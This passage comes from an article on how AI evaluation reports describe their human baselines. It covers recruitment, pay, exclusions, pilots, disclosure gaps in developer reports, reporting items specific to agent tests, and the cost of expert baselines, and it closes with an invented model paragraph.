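A report with no human baseline can still get full credit if it explains why and offers another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues expect the main reasons to be that a baseline isn't feasible, for example because of legal restrictions, or that it wouldn't be informative, for example because models already far exceed experts. The second reason depends on the quality of an earlier baseline. A developer could cite the OSWorld students' results as proof that agents have surpassed people, without testing anyone who knows the software.

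The alternatives to a human baseline also have weaknesses. Developers of less advanced models can compare them with a leading model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last while the level of danger rises. They seem to prefer asking a panel of experts which scores would be concerning. The resulting threshold is still a prediction about what a score means, and experts' estimates of task times have proved unreliable in software.

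STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed baseline can earn full credit if the report describes it honestly. A high grade means only that readers can check the work.

### An expert baseline and a crowd baseline

The test of ten penetration testers on a university network is a useful example of an expert baseline to check against these items. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a crowd baseline. It compared AI agents with 50 people on 24 games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete, such as the prisoner's dilemma and a simple form of poker.

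| Item | Ten professional testers | 50 crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Self-reported; several had found serious flaws in widely used software | Adults able to understand the instructions and rules |
| Recruitment | Word of mouth, professional organizations, online communities | Alibaba Cloud's crowdsourcing marketplace |
| Time | At least 10 hours within four days | 10 to 12 hours, in sessions of up to two hours |
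| Pay | $2,000 flat | 25 yuan an hour (about $3.50) |
| Results | A score for each person | An average for each game |
| Differences from the agents' test | People used their own judgment about what was worth their time; agents had to look for everything | Same interface and payoff rules, according to the researchers |

Lin and colleagues published the ratings behind each tester's score, so readers who disagree with the scoring formula can recalculate the ranking with a different one.

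Xie and colleagues also disclose far more than most. They describe consent, privacy, breaks, comprehension tests and grounds for exclusion. They call their participants a convenience sample and say that the results don't estimate the social preferences of any population. This limit is right because people who accept 12 hours of online games at this rate of pay may well cooperate and bluff differently from other people. Within that limit, the baseline is fairly strong, since all 50 participants played every game both with and without messages.

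In the protocol, the researchers promise to report how many people they recruited and excluded, but they give both numbers only as algebraic symbols, so readers can't tell whether they dropped two people or 200. In the entry on pay, they explain how to interpret the results if there was no performance bonus, but they don't say whether there was one. This matters because the agents were told to maximize their winnings, and someone paid by the hour has less reason to do so.

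The last gap concerns how people's reasoning was scored, and it affects one of the main findings. M3-BENCH scores what players do, say and think. For agents, the reasoning score comes from a short written explanation of each move. The data listed as collected from people include moves, winnings, response times and chat messages but no explanations, yet people have reasoning scores on every game. Xie and colleagues conclude that people are more consistent than agents across the three measures, but it is unclear what people's reasoning scores are based on.

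Kang and colleagues' account of their online study shows that the missing numbers take little space to report. Of 188 people who passed screening, 35 dropped out or failed the initial checks and 153 started. The researchers rejected 33 who didn't finish within 140 minutes and excluded 20 who had taken part in a pilot, which left 100. The time limit excluded more than a fifth of those who started. If they were slow because they were careful, the published accuracy may be too low, but if they had left the task, excluding them did no harm. The study doesn't settle which, but reporting the exclusions lets readers see the possible bias.

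### Pilots, ethics and a wider audit

STREAM's three baseline criteria don't require evaluators to describe a pilot or how they protected participants. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a broader framework, covers both. It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice, including STREAM, and sorts 730 recommendations into five stages from design to publication. It places human subjects and ethics in the design stage, and pilots and baselines in the stage before the main test.

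A pilot shows whether people understand the interface and how long they need, while researchers can still change the time limit or pay. Researchers also need to settle consent and privacy before they record anyone's screen, especially when a study has to mislead its participants, as SusBench did about its dark patterns.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a website that gathers published evaluation results and flags missing details. It includes only items likely to appear in published documents. For pilots and other early decisions, it relies on links to preregistrations, in which researchers record their plans in advance. None of the 635 benchmarks on the site had such a link, so the site has no information about their pilots.

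The median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields that the site looks for, or 10.7%. This probably makes the reporting look worse than it is, because much of the documentation comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Every agent benchmark result lacked an evaluation plan and evaluation limits. The site draws on evaluation software, leaderboards and community contributions, so a limit that appears only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. Even so, someone comparing agents on a leaderboard would have to find that appendix.

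### Developers' own reports

Developers seem to disclose less about a test than outsiders who report on the same one. Ghosh and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and somebody else reported a model's result on a benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. These settings describe the model's side of the test, so the finding is only indirect evidence about human baselines. But even when a report describes its human participants well, readers can't tell whether they faced the same test as the model without knowing how the developer ran the model.

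For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that model reports often did not describe basic methods and sometimes gave no human comparison even where one would have been highly relevant. In one of their examples, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, to open-ended questions for its o3 model report to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but a human score from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison, because the answer format affects people's scores too.

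Time pressure partly explains the omissions in reports, since companies often test models shortly before release. It is a weaker excuse for a missing human baseline, because people can take the test before the model exists. Once a developer has documented a baseline well for a fixed set of tasks, it can reuse the same description in every later report.

### What agent evaluations need to add

For tests of agents, STREAM requires evaluators to describe the agent's scaffold, tools and environment. Its item on differences could in principle cover everything else, but evaluators have to know which differences matter. Ghosh and colleagues left agent testing out of their review because good practice was only starting to develop, though they expect most of their recommendations to apply to it.

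The experiments on software, websites and hacking suggest a more specific list:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What people and agents could each see | Access to page code helped agents close pop-ups but hindered them on disguised ads |
| What each could do, including quitting and asking questions, and how the researchers answered | Operator's failure rate on dark patterns could be 0% or 31%, depending on the answer |
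| Limits on steps, time and tokens for both sides | One agent's time horizon on hacking tasks more than tripled with a higher token limit |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Taking them into account lengthened METR's time horizons by 28% to 47% |
| Who attempted which task, and how often | DECEPTICON's error bars are hard to check without this |
| Which AI tools people could use, and how the researchers checked | People got 41% of ChatBench's high-school mathematics questions right alone and 70% with GPT-4o |
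| The version of the tasks and the grader | OSWorld's maintainers have kept changing it since the students took it |

Abandoned attempts are probably the easiest of these to lose track of. An agent that gives up leaves a log file and a score of zero, but a person may just close the window, and the researcher then has to decide whether that was a failure, a withdrawal from the study or a browser crash. Researchers should report how many attempts ended this way and how they counted them.

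Readers who are told that participants "could not use AI" also need to know what the researchers did to enforce that instruction.

### What disclosure costs

A baseline can be expensive to collect, but describing it adds little to the cost. The table shows approximate pay for participants, excluding platform fees and staff time. The last row is an invented example that McCaslin and colleagues use to illustrate good reporting.

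| Baseline | People | Hours each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3-BENCH's crowd workers | 50 | 10 to 12 | About $2,000 |
| HumanVQA's main online study | 100 | Up to 2.3 | At most $3,300 |
| Professional testers on the university network | 10 | 10 or more | $20,000 |
| STREAM's imaginary panel of biologists | 15 | Up to 8 | Up to $27,000 |

Precision makes expert baselines expensive. The hypothetical biologists average 62%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 72%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many experts and cost more than $100,000. Few evaluators will pay that, so most expert baselines will stay imprecise, and reports should give the interval.

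McCaslin and colleagues tried answering their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Most of the facts are already in a recruitment advertisement, a payment record and a spreadsheet. The main exception is information that nobody recorded at the time, such as how many people abandoned a task, which may be impossible to recover a year later.

Privacy limits what a report can disclose about experts, because a detailed description of a specialist in a small field can identify them. McCaslin and colleagues allow reports to omit details likely to identify the people who grade answers, and the same allowance makes sense for baseliners. A report can give the range of years of experience and the number of baseliners in each specialty without linking the two for each person. Screen recordings are harder to anonymize, so researchers can keep them private and publish what reviewers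 found in them.

The risk of leaking test questions is a weaker reason to leave out details of a human baseline, because the number of participants, their pay and their time limit reveal nothing about the questions. Developers do have good reason to keep the tasks themselves private, since a published task can end up in a model's training data and a question about pathogens could help an attacker. If a detail is sensitive, STREAM allows a developer to give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

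The affordable minimum is one paragraph. For an invented study of an agent on office tasks, it might read:

> Forty-two office workers recruited through an online panel started the study, and two left before opening a task. The other 40 each tried ten of the 80 tasks once, giving five attempts per task. They had 15 minutes per task and typically used six. We paid them $20 an hour plus $1 per correct task. They used an ordinary browser and could abandon a task. We asked them not to use AI and found no AI use in the fifth of screen recordings we reviewed. They succeeded in 71% of attempts (95% interval 65% to 77%, allowing for repeated attempts by the same person), counting 31 abandoned attempts as failures. The same grader scored the agent on the same tasks, but the agent could also read page code and had a limit of 50 steps.

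Researchers who can spare another hour should also publish a file with one row per attempt, listing an anonymous participant ID, a task ID, the result and the time taken. The file needn't contain any test questions. Others could then calculate how similar each person's attempts are, recount the failures under a different rule, and compare a later agent with people on only the tasks both attempted.
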